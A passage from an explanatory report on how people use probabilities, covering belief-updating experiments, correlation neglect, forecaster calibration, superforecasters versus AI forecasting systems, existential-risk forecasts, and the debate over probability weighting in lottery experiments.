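Values of a and b below 1 don't prove that someone misunderstands evidence or base rates. Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that random error in people's answers can look like either bias. In the noise model from the previous section, with d = 0.1, a person whose memory held the correct 97% for the bag problem would answer 87% on average, which looks conservative. A person whose memory held the correct 8% for the mammography problem would answer 16% on average, which looks like base-rate neglect. But noise of this size can't explain an answer of 80% or 89%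 to the mammography problem.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In the experiments Benjamin reviewed where people saw a single chip or card, the more common colour always made up at least 60% of the bag. Augenblick and colleagues suspected that people would overreact, rather than underreact, to weaker evidence. They reasoned that people often know in which direction a piece of news should change their estimate, but not how far. If people fall back on a moderate response, they will react too much to weak news and too little to strong news.

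In one experiment, 500 people saw a card from one of two decks. The green deck had more spades than diamonds and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades, by either a small or a large margin. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, which made exact mental arithmetic difficult. People then gave the probability that the card came from each deck, and more accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus.

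Nearly everyone moved in the right direction. To measure how far they moved, Augenblick and colleagues defined the strength of a card, S, as the size of the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. On average, people responded as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76

The power of 0.76 shrinks the differences between strong and weak cards. Under this formula, a card that should raise a probability from 50% to 95% raises it to only about 88%, while one that should raise it to 52.5% raises it to about 54%. The formula switches from over-reaction to under-reaction when the correct answer is about 64%, and most earlier experiments had used evidence above that point.

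When the two decks were identical and the card carried no information, 96% of people answered exactly 50%, so the pattern didn't simply come from a dislike of that answer. It was stronger in early rounds and among people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking, as one would expect if it comes from uncertainty about the strength of the evidence.

People reacted more than twice as strongly as they should have to the weakest cards, but this moved their answers only a percentage point or two too far. Such small errors matter more when weak news keeps arriving, as in sport and finance. Augenblick and colleagues asked 500 basketball fans how likely a team was to win at various points in a game. The fans over-reacted to baskets in the first quarter, when a basket is weak evidence of the final result, and under-reacted in the fourth, when it is strong evidence.

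The same pattern appeared in a sports betting market with about 260,000 events, and in roughly 20 years of prices for options on the S&P 500, an index of American shares. Nobody knows the correct probability at each moment in these markets, so the researchers relied on the fact that, for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the total movement in beliefs must on average equal the total fall in uncertainty. They measured movement by squaring each change in p, the probability of the event, and adding up the squares. They measured uncertainty as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the result is known.

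Suppose a team's chance of winning goes from 50% to 60%, back to 50%, and then to 100% when it wins. The movement is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.27, but uncertainty has fallen by only 0.25. An excess in one game could be chance, but an average excess over thousands of games means that beliefs are moving more than the news justifies. Augenblick and colleagues found too much movement long before the outcome, but the excess disappeared or reversed close to it. This evidence is less direct than the card experiments because prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk and the researchers had to assume that news generally becomes more informative as the outcome approaches.

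How people react to evidence depends on the task as well as on the strength of the evidence. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, gave people the same information but asked two kinds of question. People under-reacted when inferring a hidden state, such as which kind of process was producing the results, and over-reacted when forecasting the next result. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, explain reactions to news by limits on people's attention and on how precisely they process information. Their model predicts over-reaction in complex environments. A value of *a* therefore describes a person doing a particular task and may not carry over to another.

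### Evidence that adds up and evidence that repeats

People also have to combine several pieces of evidence. If a woman's first mammogram is positive, her probability of cancer rises from 1% to 7.8%. A second positive result, from an equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's, multiplies her odds by 8.3 again and raises the probability to 41%. Piccione and Rubinstein (2024), in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people fail to see how two weak signs of a rare event can together make strong evidence. For example, someone who averages the probabilities implied by each test alone would stay at 7.8%.

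But if the second "test" is another doctor reading the first doctor's report, it may add nothing. A person who treats it as new evidence counts the same information twice, an error called correlation neglect. The same problem arises when several newspapers rely on one press agency, or when several friends have all been talking to the same person.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people notice when pieces of evidence are correlated. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated a number and earned more for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. In one round the true number was 10, and the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. One group saw these four estimates, and the best answer they could give was the average, 7.75.

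The other group saw A's figure, and then the average of A and B, of A and C, and of A and D. In this round they saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They had to pass a quiz on how the computers had produced these figures before starting, so they knew enough to recover the original estimates. For example, if A is 12 and the average of A and B is 10.5, B must be 9. Both groups had the same information, so they should have given the same answer.

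Someone who averages the four messages gets 9.88. This gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%, because A's estimate makes up all of one message and half of each of the other three. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds, always in the direction expected from double-counting.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each participant from 0 (removed all the repetition) to 1 (treated every message as independent). The median was 0.68 for people who saw the overlapping messages and 0.05 for those who saw the original estimates. Most people either handled the overlap almost perfectly or ignored it almost completely.

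The error was expensive, costing people nearly half of what they could expect to earn from their estimates. Yet when the experimenters tripled the rewards, people spent longer on the task and did no better. Three further versions of the experiment help to explain why:

- With only two computers and two messages, the error disappeared. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the second message was itself the correct answer.
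- When the experimenters kept two computers but sent four messages, the error returned, even though the necessary arithmetic was no harder.
- When people switched between rounds with overlapping messages and rounds with independent ones, the error fell substantially. They had the same calculations to do, but the contrast drew attention to the overlap.

Most people could evidently do the calculation, but many didn't realise they needed to. Warning people about shared sources is therefore more promising than teaching them arithmetic, although someone warned about newspapers may still not notice when friends share a source.

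Correlation neglect makes people's beliefs swing too far towards whatever the shared source reported. Their beliefs aren't too high or too low on average, because the source is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. Enke and Zimmermann also ran an experimental market with the same kind of messages. The repetition distorted prices, and traders learned little from seeing their profits and losses.

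### Did written problems make people look worse?

Lejarraga and Hertwig argue that psychology's view of human reasoning became more pessimistic partly because researchers changed their methods. Before the 1970s, participants often handled real objects, gave many answers and found out whether they were right. Kahneman and Tversky mostly used short written problems. To check whether this change was general, Lejarraga and Hertwig coded the experiments in Peterson and Beach's 1967 review and in the four papers that founded Kahneman and Tversky's research programme.

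| | Experiments reviewed in 1967 | Kahneman and Tversky, 1971–73 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of experiments | 163 | 30 |
| Gave participants feedback | 56% | 0% |
| Included practice | 40% | 7% |
| Used physical objects | 66% | 3% |
| Median number of answers per participant | 77.5 | 3 |

Paying participants was about equally common in both groups, so it can't explain the difference in conclusions. Later studies of base rates, the conjunction fallacy and other biases mostly followed the newer method. Lejarraga and Hertwig examined 604 experiments in total.

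This shows that the methods changed, but not that the change made people look worse. The original studies can't settle that question, because Edwards plotted hundreds of answers from each of a few people, while Kahneman and Tversky reported one typical answer from each group. Other experiments have compared the two methods directly. In 2017 Armstrong and Spaniol gave 80 younger and 80 older adults information about medical tests, either as statistics to read or as a slideshow of individual patients and their results. Those who read the statistics made errors about five times as large. In a later study by Schulze and Hertwig, people gave the correct probability 18% of the time after reading a description and 79% after seeing cases.

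A 1981 study by Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead provides supporting evidence from medicine. The doctors in the study had learned from their own practice how rare pneumonia was, and they relied heavily on that base rate when making diagnoses.

These results are strong evidence that the form of the information matters, but weaker evidence that people are good at revising probabilities, because watching cases can change the task. Someone who has seen 103 women test positive, and learned that 8 of them had cancer, can answer by remembering those numbers instead of combining a base rate with a likelihood ratio. This method is sensible, and people could often use it outside the laboratory. But a task that allows it measures how well people count and remember, while the written problem measures whether they can work out a probability from its parts.

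The argument also explains base-rate neglect better than it explains conservatism. Edwards's participants saw chips one at a time and learned at the end of each sequence which bag had produced them, but they still revised their estimates too little. Written descriptions don't always lead people to ignore base rates, either. Augenblick and colleagues described their decks in numbers, and their participants gave the prior probability almost exactly the correct weight.

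Lejarraga and Hertwig themselves warn that experience can mislead, particularly about rare events. If 1% of women have cancer, someone who sees 100 randomly chosen women screened has a 37% chance of seeing no cases of cancer. That observer would typically have seen nine or ten positive tests, all of them false alarms.

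## How closely people's probabilities match what happens

The mammography problem includes all the figures needed to calculate the correct answer. Nobody has such figures for whether a government will fall this year, so researchers check people's probabilities for real events by collecting many forecasts and counting how often the events happened.

### Building a calibration curve

To build a calibration curve, a researcher groups forecasts by their stated probability, calculates the share of events in each group that happened, and plots that share against the stated probability. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. The table shows the figures for an imaginary analyst.

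| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 6 | 15% |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% |

The analyst's curve is flatter than the diagonal because the stated probabilities are more extreme than the results justify. Psychologists call this overconfidence. Chance could explain the five-point miss at 10%, where there are only 40 forecasts, but it would rarely produce a 15-point miss in 80 forecasts.

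This analyst's Brier score of 0.21 is the sum of a calibration part, 0.0125, and a refinement part, 0.1975. Correcting the overconfidence would improve the score by only about 6%. To improve it much more, the analyst would have to get better at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

Random error can flatten a person's calibration curve even if they don't overrate their own knowledge, as the psychologists Erev, Wallsten and Budescu showed in 1994. Suppose 100 events each have a 70% chance, and a person's estimates are right on average but come out at random as either 50% or 90%. About 70% of the events will happen whichever estimate they were given, so the person looks overconfident at 90%.

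### Professions with and without feedback

Weather forecasters are the standard example of good calibration. In 1977 the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler published results for rain forecasts in Chicago, which showed that the forecast probabilities closely matched how often it rained. When forecasters gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained about 30% of the time.

The doctors in the 1981 pneumonia study did far worse. Of the patients they judged about 90% likely to have pneumonia, fewer than 20% had it. Caution may explain some of the overestimate, since missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.

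Political experts fell between the two. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts over two decades, beginning in the 1980s. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain didn't. Simple rules, such as assuming that a recent trend would continue, did better than the experts.

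Feedback is a plausible explanation for why weather forecasters' probabilities match what happens better than those of doctors and political experts. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, while doctors may never hear what happened to a patient, and political experts can wait years for an outcome and then disagree about what it was. But weather forecasters also have good physical models and an easier subject. Better evidence for the effect of feedback comes from an experiment that Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1980. They gave people detailed feedback on their calibration after each set of 200 general-knowledge questions, and most of the improvement came after the first set.

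General-knowledge questions have also produced striking evidence of overconfidence. When Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that were 98% certain to contain an unknown quantity, the true figure fell outside about 40% of the time instead of 2%. Gigerenzer and two colleagues objected in 1991 that psychologists tend to choose questions with surprising answers. On a typical set of such questions, their participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 14 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the questions were about randomly chosen pairs of German cities. The choice of questions therefore explains part of the laboratory evidence, but it can't explain the doctors' overconfidence, because they were judging the patients who came to their clinic.

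### The Good Judgment Project

The largest experiment on improving forecasts began in 2011, when IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, sponsored a tournament among five university teams. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two years.

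More than 2,000 volunteers joined in the first year. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 83% were men. They estimated the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012, and could update their estimates until the question closed, on average about 100 days after it opened. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, with or without training. The most effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, to average different estimates, and to watch for overconfidence and base-rate neglect.

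The project used Brier's original scale, which adds the squared error for "it will happen" to the squared error for "it won't". On a yes-or-no question this gives exactly twice the score used earlier in this report, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5. These are the average scores in the second year:

| Forecasters | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
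| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Training improved the scores of people working alone by 0.02 to 0.04. Joining a team improved untrained people's scores by 0.07 to 0.10. Among people in teams, training made a clear difference only in the middle period. Team members shared news and criticised each other's reasoning, and those who commented more were more accurate. In the first year, people who worked alone but could see others' forecasts did better than those who couldn't, though not as well as teams.

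The superforecasters were the top 2% from the first year, whom Mellers and colleagues put in five elite teams. In the first week of a question, they were about as accurate as untrained people working alone were in its last week. Their results did not fall back towards the average, as they should have done if their first-year success had been luck. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the same for a second year running.

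This is strong evidence that forecasting skill exists and lasts, but weaker evidence that elite teams help, because all the top performers joined one, leaving none in ordinary teams for comparison. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants, links accuracy to cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and teamwork.

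According to Mellers and colleagues, training, teams and selection all improved calibration and made people better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. People can therefore learn to give better probabilities, at least if they are educated volunteers who receive scores on questions that close within months.

### Everyday predictions

Most people never record how their predictions turn out, but they do learn roughly how long things last and how large they get. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum asked students questions such as how long a man who is now 18 will live, or how much a film will earn in total given what it has earned so far. They compared the answers with the best predictions someone could make by applying Bayes' rule to real statistics.

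Suppose a person comes across something at a random point in its course, when it has reached t out of an unknown total T. The larger the total, the less likely the person is to come across it at any particular point, so the likelihood of t is 1/T if T is at least t and zero otherwise. Multiplying this likelihood by how common each total is gives the posterior probabilities, and the best guess is the total that is equally likely to be too high or too low.

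The right way to guess therefore depends on the kind of thing:

- Life spans cluster around an average. The best guess for a man of 18 or 39 is close to that average, while for a man of 96 it is only a few years more than 96.
- Film earnings have no typical size, since most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums. If the frequency of each total falls in proportion to 1/T^γ, the best guess is 2^(1/γ) × t. With γ = 1.5, that means multiplying the earnings so far by about 1.6.
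- For the reigns of pharaohs, the best guess adds a roughly constant number of years to the reign so far.

The students' median answers followed all three patterns closely, although they overestimated how long pharaohs reigned. The close match is impressive because a single rule of thumb, such as doubling the amount so far, would have failed on most of the questions.

However, these were medians of many people's answers. In 2008 Michael Mozer, Harold Pashler and Hadi Homaei showed that such medians could look optimal even if each person knew very little. They simulated people who each remembered only two cases, such as the earnings of two films, and guessed from them using a crude rule. Individual guesses were often far off, but because the simulated people remembered different cases, the medians fitted the data about as well as Griffiths and Tenenbaum's model did.

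In 2009, Stephan Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Michael Kalish tested individuals by using each person's answer to generate that person's next question. If someone guessed that a film would earn $80 million in total, the next question might be about a film that had earned $30 million so far. Over a long series, the answers drift towards what the person believes about films in general. The results didn't fit the idea that people remember only a few cases, which suggests that many individuals know roughly how common different totals are. Combining many people's answers still improves accuracy, so the close fit of the medians overstates how well a typical person predicts.

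### AI systems as a comparison

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives another measure of how good the best human forecasters are by comparing superforecasters with AI systems. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the median public forecast dropped from second place to 22nd within a year, while superforecasters stayed first.

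By July 2026 the best AI systems had caught up with the superforecasters too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports no statistically significant difference between the two. A system from Cassi AI ranked slightly higher than the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The superforecasters had last taken part in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they also worked largely alone, without the teamwork that had helped so much in the original project, and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair.

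Forecasters on ForecastBench also saw a recent market price for each market question. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 sets of forecasts with the market price on the day they were due, and 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. Across 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, better than the market's 0.100 (on the scale from 0 to 1). The evidence that they have an edge is suggestive, but it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of forecasters tested.

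The forecasting site Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time. A score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
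| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Metaculus reports that nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that only four did in summer. The best people and the best AI systems are now about equally good at forecasting questions that resolve within a few months.

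de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, attributes the bots' success mainly to how much research they can do. In half an hour, an AI system can do work that would take a person a week. On this account, people had been using judgement partly as a substitute for analysis that they had no time to do.

### Risks with no track record

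Calibration is hardest to check for events that have never happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, they estimated the risks of disasters such as nuclear war, pandemics and an AI catastrophe. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the tournament rewarded participants both for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

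These were the median estimates for the period up to 2100, with AI specialists answering the two questions about AI:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| Humans become extinct from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Months of debate did little to reduce the disagreement between superforecasters and specialists. Each group had a reason to trust its own view, since the superforecasters had a record of accuracy and the specialists knew the subject.

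By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate overall, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

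Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Specialists' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

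These four results favour the specialists, but they aren't independent, because rapid progress in language models contributed to all of them. Specialist knowledge didn't help with climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and how high they thought the long-term risks were, so short-term accuracy didn't show whose long-term estimates to believe.

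Ordinary forecasting skill may not carry over, partly because it relies heavily on past frequencies and on the fact that most things change slowly. Metaculus tells its bots to give extra weight to the status quo. This works well for elections and interest rates, but it can fail when a technology is changing quickly. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In one of Alexander's examples, from summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the end of the year.

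Well-calibrated forecasters may underestimate an outcome once, but they don't repeatedly err in the same direction. Forecasters have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that median forecasts for that year were right or fairly close on four of five benchmarks, and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth. Even a perfect forecast of AI's capabilities would not settle whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which also depends on how AI systems behave and how people respond.

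The probabilities in dispute are also too small for an ordinary calibration curve to help. A weather forecaster whose curve is within three percentage points of the diagonal is doing very well. But the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% and the specialists' was 3%, a difference of less than three percentage points. A person could have an excellent record of forecasting elections and still be wrong about this risk by a factor of eight.

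Waiting for the result would hardly help either. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving AI until 2100, and the specialists gave it 97%. If humanity does survive, the likelihood ratio is 99.62 divided by 97, or about 1.03, so someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible would end up only 50.7% confident in the superforecasters' figure.

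## What laboratory lotteries show about using probabilities in choices

Forecasters have to estimate how likely an event is, but in a laboratory lottery the experimenters tell participants the odds, so they only have to use them. Their choices still depart from expected value in a regular pattern, which economists and psychologists have studied for half a century.

A person can turn down a favourable bet without misjudging its odds, so the dispute is about whether this pattern reflects what people want or their difficulty in valuing lotteries.

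### Certainty equivalents and the fourfold pattern

The certainty equivalent of a lottery is the sure amount that a person considers as good as playing it. Suppose a lottery has a 10% chance of paying $25 and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is $2.50. Someone who would rather play than take $3, but would rather take $4 than play, has a certainty equivalent between $3 and $4. Economists call this person risk seeking, because the lottery is worth more to them than its expected value. A risk-averse person would accept less than $2.50 instead of playing.

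Experimenters often measure certainty equivalents with a price list. Each row offers a choice between the same lottery and a sure amount, which rises by $1 from row to row. People usually choose the lottery while the sure amount is small and switch to the sure amount once it is large enough. The experimenter then picks a row at random and carries out the person's choice in that row, which gives people a reason to answer every row honestly.

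In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman named the typical results the fourfold pattern. People tend to be risk seeking when they have a small chance of a gain or a large chance of a loss, and risk averse when they have a large chance of a gain or a small chance of a loss.

### Prospect theory's weighting function

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992, explains the pattern mainly by probability weighting. In the theory, people choose as if small probabilities were larger than stated and large ones smaller. For a lottery that pays X with probability p and nothing otherwise, the certainty equivalent C satisfies

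v(C) = w(p) × v(X)

Here v is the value of an amount of money to the person, and w is the weight they give to the probability. The 1992 version uses the weighting function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

For a 10% chance of a gain, 0.1^0.61 is 0.245 and 0.9^0.61 is 0.938. Their sum is 1.183, and raising it to the power 1/0.61 gives 1.318. Dividing 0.245 by 1.318 gives a weight of about 0.19, so the person chooses as if the chance were about 19%.

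If every dollar were worth the same to the person, a 10% chance of $25 would then be worth about $4.66. But Tversky and Kahneman also estimated that the value of gaining x dollars grows in proportion to x^0.88, which is slower than the amount itself. This lowers the certainty equivalent to $3.70, still well above the expected value of $2.50. The same calculation for the other three cases gives the rest of the fourfold pattern.

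| Lottery | Expected value | Weight on the probability | Predicted certainty equivalent | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | 0.19 | $3.70 | Risk seeking |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | 0.71 | $16.99 | Risk averse |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | 0.17 | −$3.34 | Risk averse |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | 0.77 | −$18.71 | Risk seeking |

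The third row means that the person would pay $3.34 to escape a risk with an expected cost of $2.50.

Weights are different from beliefs, so someone who gives a 10% chance a weight of 0.19 may still fully accept that the chance is 10%. The weights resemble the estimates in Costello and Watts's noise model, where a person with d = 0.1 who remembers a 10% frequency reports 18% on average. But participants in a laboratory lottery see the probability on the screen, so they don't have to recall it.

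### When people learn the odds by trying

The pattern depends on how people learn the odds. In some experiments nobody states them, and people draw from each lottery as often as they like before choosing. The economist Ryan Oprea's *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) cites a large literature, including a 2004 study by Hertwig and colleagues, in which people who learned this way often chose as if rare events were less likely than they were, the reverse of the usual weighting.

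Small samples can produce this result without any weighting. Someone who draws five times from a lottery with a 10% chance of $25 has a 59% chance of never seeing the prize, and may conclude that the lottery is worthless. Someone who sees it once in five draws will think the chance is about 20%. The average of people's estimates is right, but most people underestimate the chance of winning the prize and a minority overestimate it.

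Oprea also cites evidence that probability weighting declines as people gain experience with lotteries. If the weights reflected a stable preference for long odds, experience should change them little.

### Lotteries with the risk removed

Oprea tested whether the fourfold pattern requires any risk. People saw 100 boxes. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay its contents, giving a 90% chance of $25.

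In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the computer would open all 100 boxes, add up the money and divide by 100. The mirror pays $22.50 for certain. Because there is no risk to like or dislike, anyone who values it at a different amount is making a mistake that can cost them money.

The main experiment had 184 participants, recruited online. Each used price lists to value 12 lotteries and the mirror of each one. Whether a person valued all the lotteries first or all the mirrors first was decided at random. Counting three variations of the experiment and an earlier run that had a typing error in the instructions, 673 people took part.

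The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries. On average, people overvalued a guaranteed $2.50 and undervalued a guaranteed $22.50 when the money was spread over boxes. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's valuations of the lottery and its mirror was zero.

Two tasks measured loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Before accepting an even chance of winning or losing money, people wanted the possible gain to be between 1.5 and almost 2 times the possible loss. Loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors.

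Each person also tended to behave similarly in both versions. The correlation between a person's departures from expected value in mirrors and in lotteries, measured in the direction of the usual pattern, was 0.62. Only 14% of people showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what we would expect if it came purely from a taste for or against risk. Another 59% showed it at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries.

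Oprea concludes that much of the pattern comes from complexity, meaning the effort of turning several amounts and frequencies into a single value. Many people avoid the effort by giving a rough answer, and rough answers tend to be too close to the middle of the range. Using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so hard arithmetic doesn't seem to be the reason. The pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly, who gave different answers when a task came up twice, or who did badly on a test of reflective thinking. It was weaker among university students playing for five times the money.

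If this is right, a person who gives up $3.70 for a 10% chance of $25 may not want the gamble that much. Oprea argues that governments shouldn't treat such valuations as tastes when they design policy.

### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in a 2025 working paper and attributed the original findings to a confusing experiment. Before each half of the experiment, people answered four multiple-choice questions about how the boxes would pay. As Simonsohn explains on the blog Data Colada, 75% of them got at least one question wrong. Among the other 25%, median valuations matched expected values for mirrors and followed prospect theory for lotteries.

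About 21% of participants gave answers that made no sense under either payment rule, such as putting a higher value on an option with 10 boxes of $25 than on one with 90. The rate in earlier studies of lotteries was about 3%. Even among participants who had answered every question correctly, it was 12.4%.

Careless answers can imitate probability weighting. Suppose that the price list runs from $0 to $25, and that four people in five value mirrors correctly while the fifth picks a row at random. The random answers average $12.50, so the group's mean value for the 10-box mirror is

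0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50

and its mean for the 90-box mirror is $20.50. The low value has risen and the high one has fallen, as in the fourfold pattern, although nobody in the group weights probabilities. The medians are still $2.50 and $22.50.

Careless participants are also likely to be careless in both halves of the experiment, which would produce a correlation between mirrors and lotteries. Banki and colleagues make this argument in a revision that Wu (2025) announced in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*.

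In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea objects to using medians. Among people who got every question right, the mean valuations of mirrors still showed the fourfold pattern, and about three quarters of the errors went in the direction prospect theory predicts. The correlation between a person's mirror and lottery valuations was almost the same in this group as in the full sample, where it was above 0.5 in every version of the experiment.

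Oprea adds that the questions were meant to teach people the payment rule. People could guess as often as they liked, but had to find the right answer before moving on. The share of people making errors about mirrors fell by more than half between the first and last questions that could reveal confusion between mirrors and lotteries. People who made more errors also showed a stronger fourfold pattern in the lotteries, and mistaking a mirror for a lottery can't explain that. Oprea takes this as a sign that the errors reflect low effort.

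The reply is persuasive about effort, but it doesn't answer the objection to the means, because random answers would skew them towards the middle, as the $4.50 example shows. Oprea accepts this and says that mirrors are meant to detect such behaviour. Both sides therefore agree that careless or approximate answers can create the fourfold pattern, but they disagree about how much of the pattern in ordinary lottery experiments comes from such answers. The sevenfold difference in nonsensical valuations suggests that Oprea's experiment is a poor guide to that proportion.

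A simpler task avoids the problem. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10% chance of $25, random answers push the result towards 50% for each option, not towards the fourfold pattern. Data Colada describes an experiment of this kind by Wu, in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when the options were lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Only about half of the people preferred the 10% chance in the lotteries, however, so the lottery result did not fully fit prospect theory. Oprea, in contrast, cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which such choices were nearly identical for lotteries and mirrors.

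Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, reports a further test of the valuation method, in which 55% of people put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10. This is so far above the 21% in the other reanalysis that the two figures probably measure different things. People who passed Sohn's test gave valuations of mirrors that were much closer to the correct amounts. Sohn suggests using mirrors to check whether people can state their values properly.

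### Is probability weighting supposed to be rational?

The economist Peter Wakker (2025) accepts that people can show the pattern without risk, but thinks Oprea draws the wrong conclusion from it. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, he points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented probability weighting as rational. In 1979 they wrote that such departures must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". They also based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as people's tendency to judge brightness or temperature against what they are used to.

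On this reading, finding the pattern in riskless tasks supports prospect theory, and complexity helps explain why people weight probabilities as they do. Much of the apparent conflict comes from two meanings of the word "preference". Economists usually use it for whatever a person chooses, but Oprea uses it only for what the person would choose without making mistakes.

Wakker is right that prospect theory can describe choices accurately whether or not they are wise, but an adviser still needs to know whether a client's choice is wise. The adviser could help a client who turned down a favourable gamble because they misjudged its value, but should leave the decision alone if the client turned it down because they dislike risk.

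### What makes a choice improvable

Bernheim, Lucia, Nielsen and Sprenger address this problem in *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (2026). They call a choice improvable if a planner with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and perfect reasoning would choose differently. The planner has to use the person's own goals, so a dislike of risk doesn't make a choice improvable.

A choice can be reasonable even when a better one was possible. Someone who values a small lottery by a quick rule may be right not to spend ten minutes on it, even though a planner who reasoned perfectly, instantly and without effort could do better.

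Researchers have some hope of detecting two kinds of mistake in a choice. A person may misunderstand the options or their consequences, or may understand them but fail to pick the one that best serves their goals. Bernheim and colleagues also consider a third possibility, that the person has the wrong goals, but doubt that anyone could prove it. If someone knows all the health effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the pleasure is worth it, no further fact shows that they are wrong.

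### Three tests of the same choices

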